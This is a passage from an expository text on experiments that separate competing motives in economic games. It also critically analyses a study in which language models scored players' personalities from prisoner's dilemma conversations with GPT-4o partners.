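| Helping someone in pain | The onlooker can easily leave | Concern: she still helps | Relief of her own distress: she leaves |

The method assumes that the change affects only the motive in question. Most objections to these experiments are that the change affected something else too.

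### Fairness or fear of rejection

As in Manski's example, an even split in the ultimatum game may come from fairness or from fear that the other player will reject anything less. Forsythe's group tested this by comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game, where the recipient can't refuse. A proposer motivated only by fairness should offer the same amount in both games, while a selfish one who fears rejection should give nothing as a dictator.

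Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, found significantly different outcomes in the ultimatum and dictator games when players were paid. Ultimatum proposers offered close to half the money on average, while dictators gave roughly a quarter, so fairness alone can't explain the ultimatum offers. But more than half of the dictators still gave something, so fear of rejection isn't the whole explanation either. Doubling the stakes from $5 to $10 did not change these results, but the ultimatum results could not be replicated without real payment.

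The main objection is that taking away the recipient's right to refuse may also change what seems fair. A proposer may feel that someone with a say in the outcome deserves a larger share, or a dictator may think the experimenter meant her to keep the money. Part of the drop from a half to a quarter would then have a cause other than fear of refusal.

### Trust or generosity

In a trust game, a sender may hope to get money back, or she may simply want the receiver to have it. The receiver's motives are unclear too. He may return money to repay the sender's kindness, or because he would share with anyone who had less than he did. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separated these motives with three games, using different students for each:

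- **The ordinary trust game (32 pairs).** Both players started with $10, and the experimenter tripled whatever the sender gave.
- **A game without returns (30 pairs).** The sender had the same choice, but the receiver could not send anything back.
- **A game without a sender's choice (32 pairs).** Each pair started with the amounts that a pair in the ordinary game had after the sender's move. The receiver could give money to the other player, who had done nothing to earn his gratitude.

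| | Ordinary trust game | Game that removes trust or gratitude |
|---|---|---|
| Average amount sent | $5.97 | $3.63 |
| Average amount returned | $4.94 | $2.06 |

Even when receivers could not return any money, senders gave $3.63 on average, about 61% of what they sent in the ordinary game. Cox attributes the remaining $2.34 to trust. Receivers returned $2.88 more after a sender had chosen to be generous, and he attributes this difference to reciprocity.

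The evidence for trust is stronger, since Cox found a clear difference in the amounts sent with all three statistical tests. For the amounts returned, two analyses showed a clear difference, one was borderline and one showed none.

Cox discusses two objections from the paper's reviewers. One is that a sender in the ordinary game may send less because she would feel angry if the receiver kept everything, so the experiment would underestimate how much of the sending depends on trust. The other is that people may think of different rules of fairness in the three games. Cox's analysis assumes that each person has the same preferences in all three, and he left testing this to later researchers.

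*Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) notes that the comparison uses different people in each game. Subtracting one average from the other also assumes that the motives' effects add together, which may not be true. Four of the 30 senders in the game without returns gave away their whole $10. People like them couldn't have sent more in the ordinary game, however much they trusted the receiver, so the subtraction would put their trust at zero.

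### Trust or a taste for risk

Sending money to a stranger is also a gamble, so a willing sender may just be comfortable with risk. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, tested this with 204 senders in Mannheim. For 96 of them, another person decided how much to return. For the other 108, a computer set the amount, following the pattern of returns by people in an earlier experiment. The senders knew whether they were dealing with a person or a computer.

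Each sender also made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid €2.00 or €1.60, and a riskier one, which paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of winning the larger prize rose from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the last. The earlier a sender switched to the riskier lottery, the more risk-seeking they were. If sending money is just another gamble, these choices should predict how much people send in both conditions.

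The table combines the two versions of each condition and shows how many senders gave up at least 4 of their 10 units.

| Lottery choices | A person decides the return | A computer decides the return |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 23 of 38 (61%) | 20 of 33 (61%) |
| Risk-neutral | 25 of 35 (71%) | 33 of 49 (67%) |
| Risk-seeking | 16 of 23 (70%) | 24 of 26 (92%) |

Risk-seeking senders were much more willing than others to send money when a computer decided the return, but only slightly more willing when a person did. Houser and colleagues conclude that trusting people isn't closely tied to a taste for risk, although they say their experiment may have missed a more complicated link.

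The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The gap between risk-seeking and risk-averse senders was 32 percentage points with a computer and 9 points with a person. These gaps differ by 23 points, but with so few people the margin of error on that difference is about 31 points. A significant effect in only one condition does not establish that the two effects differ. The lottery choices also had no simple correlation with the amounts sent in either condition. A pattern appeared only after the researchers sorted people into three groups, though they took the group boundaries from earlier work instead of choosing them to fit the data.

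In one of the computer versions, another person received whatever the computer did not return. Senders gave 5.0 units on average then and 5.2 when nobody else benefited, so generosity apparently added nothing. That seems to conflict with Cox's finding that people send money even when they can't get any back. Perhaps generosity makes little difference once someone already has a selfish reason to send, which would support the objection that motives don't simply add together.

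People may also dislike being let down by another person more than they dislike bad luck. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) gave 85 decision-makers a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. Each stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which they would take the gamble. In one group, chance decided the outcome and nobody else was affected. In another, chance also decided a second person's payoff. In the third, which played a trust game, the second person chose between $15 each and a split of $22 for themselves and $8 for the decision-maker.

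Someone who cares only about average earnings should accept any chance above 2/7, or about 29%. The lowest chance people would accept averaged 37% when they gambled alone, 32% when the gamble also decided another person's payoff, and 54% in the trust game. Each person's possible payoffs were the same in the last two games, so concern for the other person's earnings can't easily explain the gap between them.

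A short calculation puts a rough price on the difference. At the lowest acceptable chance $m$, the gamble is worth the same as the certain $10. If the decision-maker values money in proportion to its amount, and $B$ is what the bad outcome is worth to them, then

$$10 = 15m + B(1-m) \quad\Rightarrow\quad B = \frac{10 - 15m}{1-m}$$

$B$ is about $7.65 when $m = 0.32$, close to the $8 the person would receive, and about $4.13 when $m = 0.54$. For a person with the average answers, receiving $8 because of someone's choice was therefore about $3.50 worse than receiving it by chance.

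Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this a betrayal cost, but they list other possible explanations. People may dislike giving up control, find it unpleasant to judge a stranger's honesty, or not want to owe their earnings to someone's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser consider betrayal more likely because, in other experiments, employers paid to punish workers who had let them down. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later found that people in six countries generally demanded better odds when the risk came from another person. This reduces the worry about a small sample from Boston but does not rule out the other explanations.

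### Kindness or confusion

Some players cooperate only because they have misunderstood the game. Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, divided 120 students equally between three versions of a public goods game. They played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round. Each round, a player received 60 tokens. She could keep each token for a cent or put it into a common pot that paid half a cent to every member of the group, including her. Each token she put in the pot therefore cost her half a cent and gave the other four members two cents between them.

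In the ordinary version, both kind and confused people might contribute. In another, Andreoni paid players by how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing now only helped other players overtake the contributor, and the group as a whole could not gain. Anyone who still contributed was probably confused. A third version kept the ordinary payments but told players their rank, because knowing it might change behaviour by itself.

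Players contributed 44% of their tokens in the ordinary version, 23% when they also learned their rank, and 13% when their rank determined their pay. To estimate how much cooperation came from each motive, Andreoni counted the people who contributed anything in each version. He treated those who contributed when rank determined pay as confused. He attributed the additional contributors in the version with rank information to kindness, and left the further increase in the ordinary version unclassified.

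| Share of all cooperation | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 81% | 27% | 14% | 33% |
| Kindness | 31% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Either | −13% | 13% | 36% | 23% |

The figure is negative because, in the first round, slightly more people contributed in the version with rank information than in the ordinary one. The shares come from subtracting the result for one group of 40 people from the result for another.

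Confusion explains most of the cooperation in the first round. This complicates the earlier suggestion that the opening rounds of a repeated game may reveal more about agreeableness than later ones, because players may also understand the game least in the opening rounds. However, a choice between two moves is easier to understand than Andreoni's tokens.

The rank payments may have confused some players, which would make the estimate for confusion too high. Andreoni also found that one player whom the method counted as confused understood the incentives and had contributed late in the game to "give others a chance". In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban used computers as the other group members to avoid this upward bias, and still attributed about half of all contributions to confusion.

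Experiments in which people play with computers also cast doubt on whether conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do, are as fair-minded as economists had generally thought. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people divide into the same types when they play with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, about half of the players in such experiments are conditional cooperators, much as in games between people. This happens even though players first answer questions meant to check that they understand the rules.

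Researchers still disagree about how many players are confused, and the estimate depends on which questions are used to test comprehension. Wang and colleagues required players to pass a quiz before starting and reported that only 2.5% misunderstood the game in one experiment and 4% in another. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (2024), Strømland, Koppel and colleagues replied that 74% of the players in the second experiment passed the quiz but got Burton-Chellew's original comprehension question wrong.

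Another experiment compared players who could see their own earnings with players who couldn't. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that information about earnings caused the largest fall in contributions, whether or not players could also see what others had contributed. We would expect this if selfish people were gradually learning the game. More than half of the participants also said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

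However, someone who matches a computer's contributions may have a different reason for matching people's contributions. A fair-minded person, for example, may match a computer's out of habit. The computer experiments show that conditional cooperation can occur without anyone to be kind to, so a researcher can't treat it as proof of fairness, but fairness may still be a motive when the other players are human.

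### Guilt or dislike of inequality

Receivers in a trust game often return about half of what they get. Some may want both players to end up with equal amounts, while others may feel guilty about disappointing a sender who expects half. Both motives lead to the same payment in the ordinary game.

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated them by hiding information from the sender. The sender believed that the experimenter always multiplied the money by four. On some trials the experimenter actually multiplied it by two or six, and only the receiver knew. If the sender gave up all $10 and expected half of the resulting $40, a receiver with each motive would return the following:

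| Receiver's motive | $20 available | $40 available | $60 available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes inequality | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| Feels guilty about disappointing the sender | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Follows whichever principle costs less | $10 | $20 | $20 |
| Wants the most money | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The first three receivers behave the same way when the multiplier is four. With the other multipliers, a receiver motivated by guilt still returns the same amount every time, while one who dislikes inequality returns more when more is available. A receiver who follows whichever principle costs less returns an equal share when there is less money than the sender thinks, and the amount the sender expects when there is more. Van Baar and colleagues call this moral opportunism.

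*Recovering Individual Emotional States from Sparse Ratings Using Collaborative Filtering* describes a sample of 66 students in Nijmegen who each made 80 decisions as a receiver. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices and found that people used different strategies consistently. *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population* reports that about 40% mainly dislike inequality, 10% mainly avoid guilt and 40% are opportunists.

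Brain scans provide some independent support. Van Baar and colleagues found markedly different patterns of activity in people guided by guilt and people guided by dislike of inequality, even on trials where both made the same choice. But the researchers classified these people by their choices on other trials, so the scans can't confirm that "guilt" is the right name for the motive. Someone who returns the expected amount may instead regard the sender's expectation as a promise to keep, or want to avoid suspicion.

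### Concern for others or wanting to appear fair

Someone who gives money in a dictator game may only want to appear fair, to the experimenter or to herself. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this by letting dictators avoid finding out how their choice would affect the recipient's payoff.

In the basic version, a dictator could take $6 and leave the other person $1, or take $5 and leave $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In the other version, the dictator still received $6 or $5, but there was an even chance that the other person's two payoffs had been swapped. Taking the $6 could then leave the other person $5 and harm nobody. Dictators could find out for free whether the payoffs had been swapped by clicking a button.

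Someone who cares about the other person should click, but about 44% of dictators didn't. Among dictators whose payoffs were the same as in the basic version, only 38% chose the equal split. Much of the apparent fairness in the basic version therefore seems to have depended on having no excuse.

The two percentages for equal splits come from only 19 and 16 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Staying ignorant also required no action, so some dictators may not have bothered to click. In 2014, Zachary Grossman reported that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to find out, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant. Some dictators still deliberately avoided finding out when both choices required a click, but inaction probably explains a good part of the original result.

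The experiment is also consistent with weak but genuine concern. A person may share willingly when the harm is in front of her but not go looking for it. She cares about the other person in one sense, but not enough for us to predict that she will help when it is easy to look away.

### Concern for others or relief from distress

Helping a person in pain also relieves the helper, who no longer has to watch. The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to separate concern for the person from the desire for this relief in an experiment published in 1981. They had 44 female students watch a woman called Elaine, who appeared to be receiving electric shocks, and gave them the chance to take her place.

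Some participants could leave after watching two of the ten rounds of shocks, while others would have to watch all ten unless they helped. If people help only to end their own discomfort, they should help much less when they can leave. The researchers also tried to vary how much empathy participants felt by telling them that Elaine's interests and values were either similar to or different from their own.

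| | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to leave | 18% helped | 91% helped |
| Hard to leave | 64% helped | 82% helped |

When Elaine seemed different from them, only 18% of the people who could leave helped her, as expected if people help to relieve their own distress. When she seemed similar, 91% helped even though they could leave. Batson took this as evidence that empathy produces a real wish to benefit the other person. Each percentage comes from just 11 people, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

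Robert Cialdini and his colleagues replied in 1987 that people who feel for Elaine may stay sad even after leaving the room, and may help her to cheer themselves up. To test this, they convinced some participants that a drug was temporarily preventing their mood from changing, so that helping could not improve it. People who felt strong empathy then helped less, which suggests that such people help partly to feel better.

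Batson's group responded in 1989 with the opposite test. They told some participants that an upcoming experience would improve their mood anyway, which should have removed the need to help in order to feel better. Empathetic people helped just as much. In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues proposed another explanation, that people help those they feel close to because they see part of themselves in them. On this view, it is hard to say whether such help is selfish.

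This dispute shows that an experiment can separate two motives only if they would lead people to act differently in it. Making it easy to leave is a good test of whether people help to avoid watching someone suffer. But it can't distinguish concern for the sufferer from a wish to relieve a sadness that would persist after leaving, because people with either motive would stay.

### From a group to one person

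Most of these experiments put different people in each condition, so they can show that a motive affects behaviour in a group, and sometimes by how much, but not which members had it. In Cox's ordinary trust game, 26 of 32 senders (81%) sent something. When the recipient could not return any money, 19 of 30 (63%) did. Trust evidently led some people to send money who otherwise would not have.

Even if both percentages were exact, the share of people who send money only when they can hope for a return could be anywhere from 18% to 37%. It is 18% if everyone who gives without hope of a return also sends money in the ordinary game, and 37% if everyone who gives nothing without that hope sends money in the ordinary game. Someone who sent money in the ordinary game therefore had a 22% to 45% chance of being a person who would have sent nothing without the prospect of a return. Testing more people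 would make the two percentages more precise, but it wouldn't eliminate this range, because no one played both games.

Averages can hide individual differences in another way. Houser and colleagues point out that a group may send the same average amount in a trust game and a gamble even if each person's two decisions are unrelated. Cautious people may be more trusting than bold ones, and the averages could still match by coincidence.

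Testing the same person in several conditions, as van Baar and colleagues did with 80 decisions per receiver, avoids this problem. But a participant who sees several conditions may guess what the researcher is looking for or try to appear consistent. The result also depends on which motives the researcher included. A model that includes only guilt, inequality, opportunism and greed will assign one of these to a receiver who is actually keeping a promise.

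Because of the opportunists, one well-chosen situation may still not be enough to identify a motive. Suppose a researcher sees a receiver make one decision, with the multiplier of two, and the receiver returns half. About 40% of people would do this because they dislike inequality and another 40%, the opportunists, because it is cheaper, so the chance that this receiver dislikes inequality is only one in two. With the multiplier of six, a receiver who returns what the sender expects could be one of the 10% who avoid guilt or one of the 40% who are opportunists, so the chance that the motive is avoiding guilt is one in five. To tell an opportunist from the other two types, the researcher has to see the same person decide in both situations.

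## A test in which language models scored players of a prisoner's dilemma

Zhang and colleagues also observed each person in several situations, but varied the partner's personality and kept the payoffs the same. They reasoned that people show different sides of themselves to different partners, so scores based on a player's games with five partners should be more accurate than scores based on games with one. The study tests that idea directly, but it is a much weaker test of why people cooperate, because no version of the game removed the strategic reasons for cooperating.

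### Five partners and thirty rounds

The players were 42 students at a Chinese university, half of them women, with an average age of 22. Each completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory in Chinese, then played six rounds with each of five partners in random order. In every round, players could talk with their partners by voice or text for as long as they liked before both sides chose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs were the 2, 3, 0 and 0 points analysed earlier.

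The partners were programs running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Each was prompted to be extremely high in one Big Five trait, to show the trait in its talk and choices without naming it, and to earn as many points as possible. Between rounds, each program summarised what had happened and planned ahead, so the agreeable partner could react to repeated defection and still seem agreeable.

Three personality experts read a third of the conversations without knowing which trait each partner was meant to have, and rated the partners between 4.5 and 4.8 out of 5 on the intended traits. But the partners also differed in other ways. When the programs filled in the questionnaire themselves, the extraverted partner scored 4.4 for agreeableness and the neurotic one 1.8. Zhang, Ma and colleagues reanalysed the same games in *Words or Deeds?* (2026) and found that the agreeable partner cooperated in 89%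 of rounds and the neurotic one in 68%. A player who treated the agreeable partner well may have been responding to its warmth or returning its cooperation.

The researchers wanted players to act naturally instead of playing to win. They used a storyline about a secret organisation to tell players to follow their true thoughts, and they hid the score and the number of rounds. Players received $10 for taking part, regardless of their points. In the 2011 experiment by Lönnqvist and colleagues, personality predicted choices in a prisoner's dilemma only when people played for money. However, the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues found similar correlations for agreeableness with real and hypothetical payments, so the lack of money at stake may not matter much here.

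### From thirty rounds to five scores

Six language models, all since superseded, scored every player from 1 to 5 on each trait without seeing scored examples. They received the conversations and choices, along with GPT-5.4's emotion label for each thing the player said and its notes on the traits the player seemed to show in each round. The models were instructed to look first for behaviour that stayed the same with all five partners, then for behaviour that changed, and to combine the two.

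Zhang and colleagues compared the scores with the players' own questionnaire answers and, separately, with ratings by four senior doctoral students in psychology who had read the complete records. The table shows the mean absolute error against the questionnaire, averaged over the five traits.

| Scoring model | Best single partner | All five partners | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.780 | 0.606 | 22% |
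| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.107 | 0.861 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.880 | 0.735 | 16% |
| GLM-5 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.706 | 0.607 | 14% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.890 | 0.793 | 11% |

Every model did better with all five partners. (The text of the paper gives the smallest reduction as 3.4%, for Kimi-K2.5, but the errors it reports for that model give 11%.)

One player, for example, scored 3.62 for neuroticism on the questionnaire. Estimates from games with a single partner ranged from 1.80 with the agreeable partner, where the player was calm, to 4.30 with the extraverted one, where the player complained of enormous pressure. The estimate from all five games was 3.80. Zhang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often extra partners help.

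### Whether variety or quantity helped

Five partners also provide five times as many rounds as one. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the first round with each partner and the second round with one of them, six rounds in total. They repeated this using each partner's second round in turn and averaged the results.

| Trait | Neurotic partner, six rounds | Five partners, six rounds | Five partners, thirty rounds |
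|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.567 | 0.490 | 0.448 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.555 |
| Extraversion | 0.609 | 0.561 | 0.533 |
| Agreeableness | 0.853 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
| Neuroticism | 0.810 | 0.627 | 0.661 |
| **Average** | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.607 |

The neurotic partner was the best single partner for GPT-5.4, but six rounds spread over five partners gave a lower average error. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety.

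That is plausible, but the comparison matched the number of rounds and not the amount of talk. An earlier paper on the same players, *Rethinking Personality Assessment from Human-Agent Dialogues* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2025), reports about six turns of conversation in the first round and about four in each later one. Five first rounds and one second round therefore contain about 34 turns, while a complete game contains about 25. First rounds may also be better evidence. Several models in the earlier paper made smaller errors after reading one round with a partner than after reading all six. Claude Sonnet 4's error, for example, was 0.652 after one round and 0.716 after six. Some of the apparent benefit of variety may therefore come from using mostly first rounds.

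Seeing rounds with several partners did not help GPT-5.4 score agreeableness. With six rounds from five partners, its error was higher than with the neurotic partner alone. With all thirty rounds, its error was 0.841, still the highest for any of the five traits and not significantly better than with any single partner. GLM-5 scored agreeableness significantly better with several partners than with any single one.

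Models may also not make full use of differences between partners. In *Words or Deeds?*, Zhang and colleagues asked eight other models, all with freely downloadable weights, to predict each of a player's choices. In the last four games, players cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable partner and 54.5% with the extraverted one. The models predicted 64.5% and 63.1%, although they had seen the partners' earlier choices and the conversations. Predicting choices is a different task from scoring traits, and these models were smaller than most of the scoring models. Still, if the scoring models also barely detect how a player's behaviour changes between partners, that change can't help them much in scoring traits.

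### The direction of an error and its size

Zhang and colleagues split the mean absolute error for each trait into overestimates and underestimates to find out whether the models scored people too high or too low. For conscientiousness, overestimates made up more than 80% of the error even with all five partners. If the share for GPT-5.4 was 80%, its error of 0.555 would consist of 0.444 in overestimates and 0.111 in underestimates, and its average score would be 0.33 too high.

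The models mostly underestimated openness, agreeableness and neuroticism, while their errors for extraversion were fairly balanced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training models to give answers people approve of may lead them to describe players as more conscientious and calmer than they are. But people also value openness and agreeableness, so this training should have raised those scores. The researchers suggest two reasons why it didn't. One is that a game about cooperating and defecting gives players few ways to show curiosity, imagination or a love of art. The other is that the models struggle to tell whether a player cooperates out of agreeableness, strategy or risk aversion.

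Tests of these explanations have to treat the direction of the models' errors separately from their size. The models tended to score openness too low, yet GPT-5.4's error was smallest for openness, at 0.448. The earlier paper reports the spread of the players' own answers, which helps in judging how large each error is. The last column uses the rule of 0.8 standard deviations to estimate the error from giving every player the group's average.

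| Trait | Average self-rating | Standard deviation | Models' main error | GPT-5.4, all five partners | Giving everyone the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.47 | 0.62 | Too low | 0.448 | 0.50 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.13 | 0.53 | Too high | 0.555 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 0.67 | Balanced | 0.533 | 0.54 |
| Agreeableness | 3.76 | 0.38 | Too low | 0.841 | 0.30 |
| Neuroticism | 2.95 | 0.61 | Too low | 0.661 | 0.49 |

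GPT-5.4 did slightly better than the constant guess on openness, about the same on extraversion and worse on the other three traits. If scores follow a bell curve, the constant guess has an average error of about 0.45 across the traits. Whatever the distribution, that error can't exceed the average standard deviation of 0.56. The model's average error was higher, at 0.607.

The model may still have ranked the players well but scored them all too low, like scorer B in the invented example. A correlation between its scores and the questionnaire scores would show how well it ranked them, but Zhang and colleagues report neither correlations nor the spread of the model's scores.

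### Whether the game hides openness

The evidence on openness is mixed. Players could talk about anything, and some talked about more than the game. In the earlier paper, one exchange with the agreeable partner moves on to *Doctor Who*, *The Little Prince* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. GPT-5.4's error on openness was also significantly lower when it read games with all five partners than with any one of them. More games therefore seem to have helped, although Zhang and colleagues argue that more games of the same kind can't make up for a lack of outlets. But the model might only have given everyone higher scores after reading more, which would reduce the error without helping it tell players apart.

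The errors made by human readers give the first explanation more support. After reading one round with a partner, the four psychology students missed the players' own openness scores by 0.58 to 0.71 points on average. After reading all six rounds, they missed by 0.81 to 0.94. This was their largest error on any trait, and larger than the constant guess would produce. They may have treated a lack of evidence as evidence of low openness. A player who talks only about points can look unimaginative, and five more rounds of the same talk may make a low score seem better justified.

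### Whether ambiguous cooperation lowers the agreeableness scores

If ambiguity in the games caused the large errors on agreeableness, it should have affected everyone who read them. In the earlier paper, the same four readers made their smallest errors on agreeableness, between 0.51 and 0.57 after six rounds. Language models that read the same games varied enormously:

| Scorer, after six rounds with a partner | Error on agreeableness | Rank of this error among the five traits |
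|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.515 | Smallest |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.536 | Smallest |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.606 | Smallest |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.613 | Second smallest |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.020 | Second largest |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.170 | Largest |

The motives behind the players' moves were equally unclear to all these scorers, so ambiguity alone can't explain why one model's error was more than twice another's. The smaller errors don't show that those scorers understood the motives, either. The players' own agreeableness scores all lay between 3.0 and 4.56, so giving everyone the average would have produced an error of at most 0.38. A scorer that assumes most people are fairly agreeable will do well here even if it can't tell one player from another.

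A simpler explanation for the low scores is the scale. Zhang and colleagues told the models that 2.8 to 3.2 was "average" and 3.3 to 4.0 was "high", but the average player in this group had an agreeableness score of 3.76. A model that thought a typical player was of average agreeableness and gave her a 3 would score her 0.76 too low. Giving all 42 players a 3 would have produced the same error, which is smaller than GPT-5.4's 0.841. If nearly all of GPT-5.4's errors on this trait were underestimates, it gave players about 2.9 on average, which is within the range it had been told was average.

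The trait description may have pushed scores in the same direction. The instructions list "balances cooperation and self-interest" as a sign of medium agreeableness, and players cooperated in 64.5% of rounds, which fits that description fairly well. But a typical student in this group could apparently have a mixed record in a game with points at stake and still rate their own agreeableness well above 3.

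The average self-rating was 3.47 for openness and 3.10 for extraversion, so the scale would also explain why the models underestimated openness and why their errors on extraversion were balanced. It doesn't explain the errors on conscientiousness or neuroticism, whose average self-ratings were close to 3, and it can't fully explain those on agreeableness, because models given the same scale in the earlier paper made such different errors. Zhang and colleagues recommend calibrating each trait separately, which would correct a shared shift of this kind but would not help a model tell agreeable players from calculating ones.

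The researchers also did not test how much the players' choices contributed to the agreeableness scores. When they removed both the emotion labels and the trait notes, GPT-5.4's error on agreeableness rose from 0.841 to 0.958. But they did not remove the record of cooperation and defection while keeping the conversations, or the reverse. A player's blunt way of speaking could therefore have lowered the scores as much as doubt about why the player cooperated.

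### What the moves leave open about motive

The players' motives remained unclear. There was no condition in which only kind players had a reason to cooperate, and nobody asked players to explain their choices. The models may have confused kindness with strategy or caution, but the experiment could not confirm or rule out this interpretation of their errors.

Because players were not told the number of rounds, their first game also could not show how they act in a round they know is the last. *Words or Deeds?* reports that cooperation still fell from 82.4% in the first round to 42.4% in the sixth. Every game lasted six rounds, so players could learn when to expect the end, and some may have defected for that reason. Trust may also have broken down, or players may have become bored, since they talked less after the first round. Comparing the sixth round of each player's first game with the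 sixth round of later games would help separate these explanations, because players in their first game had less reason to expect the end.

Players' statements are ambiguous too. In the last four games, players who said they would cooperate defected 27.6% of the time, and nearly half of all defections came straight after such a statement. Some of these players were probably trying to get their partner to cooperate so they could take the 3 points, while others may have changed their minds. A friendly conversation before a move is therefore weak evidence that the move was kind.

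Language models seem to trust such statements too much. The eight models in *Words or Deeds?* correctly predicted 65% of the choices in which players broke their word when the current conversation was left out, but only 17% when it was included. Adding a list of what the player had said and then done in earlier rounds corrected much of this excess trust. If the scoring models were equally trusting, we would expect them to rate agreeableness too high, not too low, although unlike those eight, they saw what each player chose.

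Cooperation also benefited nobody except the player, because the partner was a program and its points were worth nothing to it. Zhang and colleagues rely on research showing that people apply social habits to computers, and a kind person may well be polite to a program. But when asked how much they felt they were with another person, players averaged 4.23 on a seven-point scale, barely above the midpoint. An agreeable player who saw no one to be kind to might have treated the game as a puzzle and defected. A low score would then be a reasonable reading of her moves but a poor estimate of her personality.

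Players' personalities were only weakly related to their choices. Players cooperated more with a partner built around a trait on which they scored high, but only by 3 percentage points per standard deviation of the trait, or about a fifth of a round in a six-round game. The analysis was exploratory, and the plausible range for the increase is from almost nothing to 6 points.

### What agreement between experts shows

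Zhang and colleagues report that the four expert raters had a reliability of 0.937 for agreeableness, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. They take high figures like this as a sign that the games contain identifiable signals of personality. The figure describes the average of all four raters. For a single rater it is 0.788, and the standard formula for combining raters gives the higher number:

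$$\frac{4 \times 0.788}{1 + 3 \times 0.788} \approx 0.937$$

Both figures show that the experts ranked the players in much the same order, but people reading the same games can all make the same mistake. According to the earlier paper, the experts also worked from the same instructions as its language models. Agreement did not make the experts accurate on openness, which had the highest reliability of any trait, 0.956, but also their largest error against the players' own answers.

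The models did not look more accurate when compared with the experts instead of the questionnaire. With all five partners, GPT-5.4's average error was between 0.716 and 0.836, depending on the expert, compared with 0.607 against the questionnaire. All six models still did better with five partners than with one, whichever expert they were compared with. Zhang and colleagues report these errors only as averages over the five traits, so we can't tell whether agreeableness was also the trait the models scored least accurately against the experts.

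They do report how much the extra partners improved the scoring of each trait. For agreeableness, there are 30 comparisons between five partners and one, five for each model. The improvement was significant in 25 of them when the criterion was the experts' average rating, but in only 15 when it was the questionnaire. These counts are only a rough guide because the comparisons all involve the same 42 people. They fit the possibility that, with more games to read, the models came closer to how an expert would interpret the play, but not as close to how the players see themselves.

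## Errors added by the person or model that reads the evidence

An expert who reads six cooperative moves has to decide how much of the cooperation came from the player and how much from the game. She may see kindness in moves that almost anyone would have made, or suspect a selfish motive and miss real kindness. Psychologists have studied both mistakes in people since the 1960s, and language models may make them too.

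### How people allow for the situation

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described a discounting principle, which is that an observer gives a possible cause less weight when other plausible causes are present. Bayes' rule shows how far this should go. Suppose 40% of players are kind. In a game with no selfish reason to cooperate, 90% of kind players and 20% of the others cooperate, so a cooperative move raises the probability that a player is kind to 75%. If the game also rewards cooperation, 95% of kind players and 80% of the others might cooperate. The same move then gives

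$$P(\text{kind} \mid \text{cooperation}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.95}{0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.44$$

Because of the reward, cooperation is only weak evidence of kindness, so the observer's estimate should return to nearly the 40% she started with. It should not fall below 40%, because kind players still cooperate at least as often as the others.

In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris tested how well people allow for the situation when judging a writer's attitude. Students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against) to 70 (strongly for). Some believed the writer had chosen which side to argue, and others believed the writer had been told which side to take.

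| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Writer was assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The students made some allowance for the assignment, since the gap was half as large when the side was assigned. But if an assigned essay reveals nothing about its writer's opinion, there should have been no gap. Psychologists use the term "correspondence bias" for this tendency to infer a disposition from a constrained act.

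The remaining gap isn't necessarily a mistake. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick pointed out in 1995 that how much an observer should discount a cause depends on their other beliefs, such as how reliably each cause produces the act. A student who thinks that many opponents of Castro would refuse to praise him, or would do it badly, can reasonably treat a fluent essay in his favour as some evidence that the writer supports him.

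The evidence of error is better for people who are busy. In 1988 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed students silent films of a woman who looked anxious. Students who knew that she was discussing embarrassing topics mostly allowed for this when they judged how anxious she was in general. Those who also had to memorise the topics did not, even though they remembered them well. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people first see a trait in the behaviour and then correct for the situation, and that the correction takes effort.

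### When observers suspect an ulterior motive

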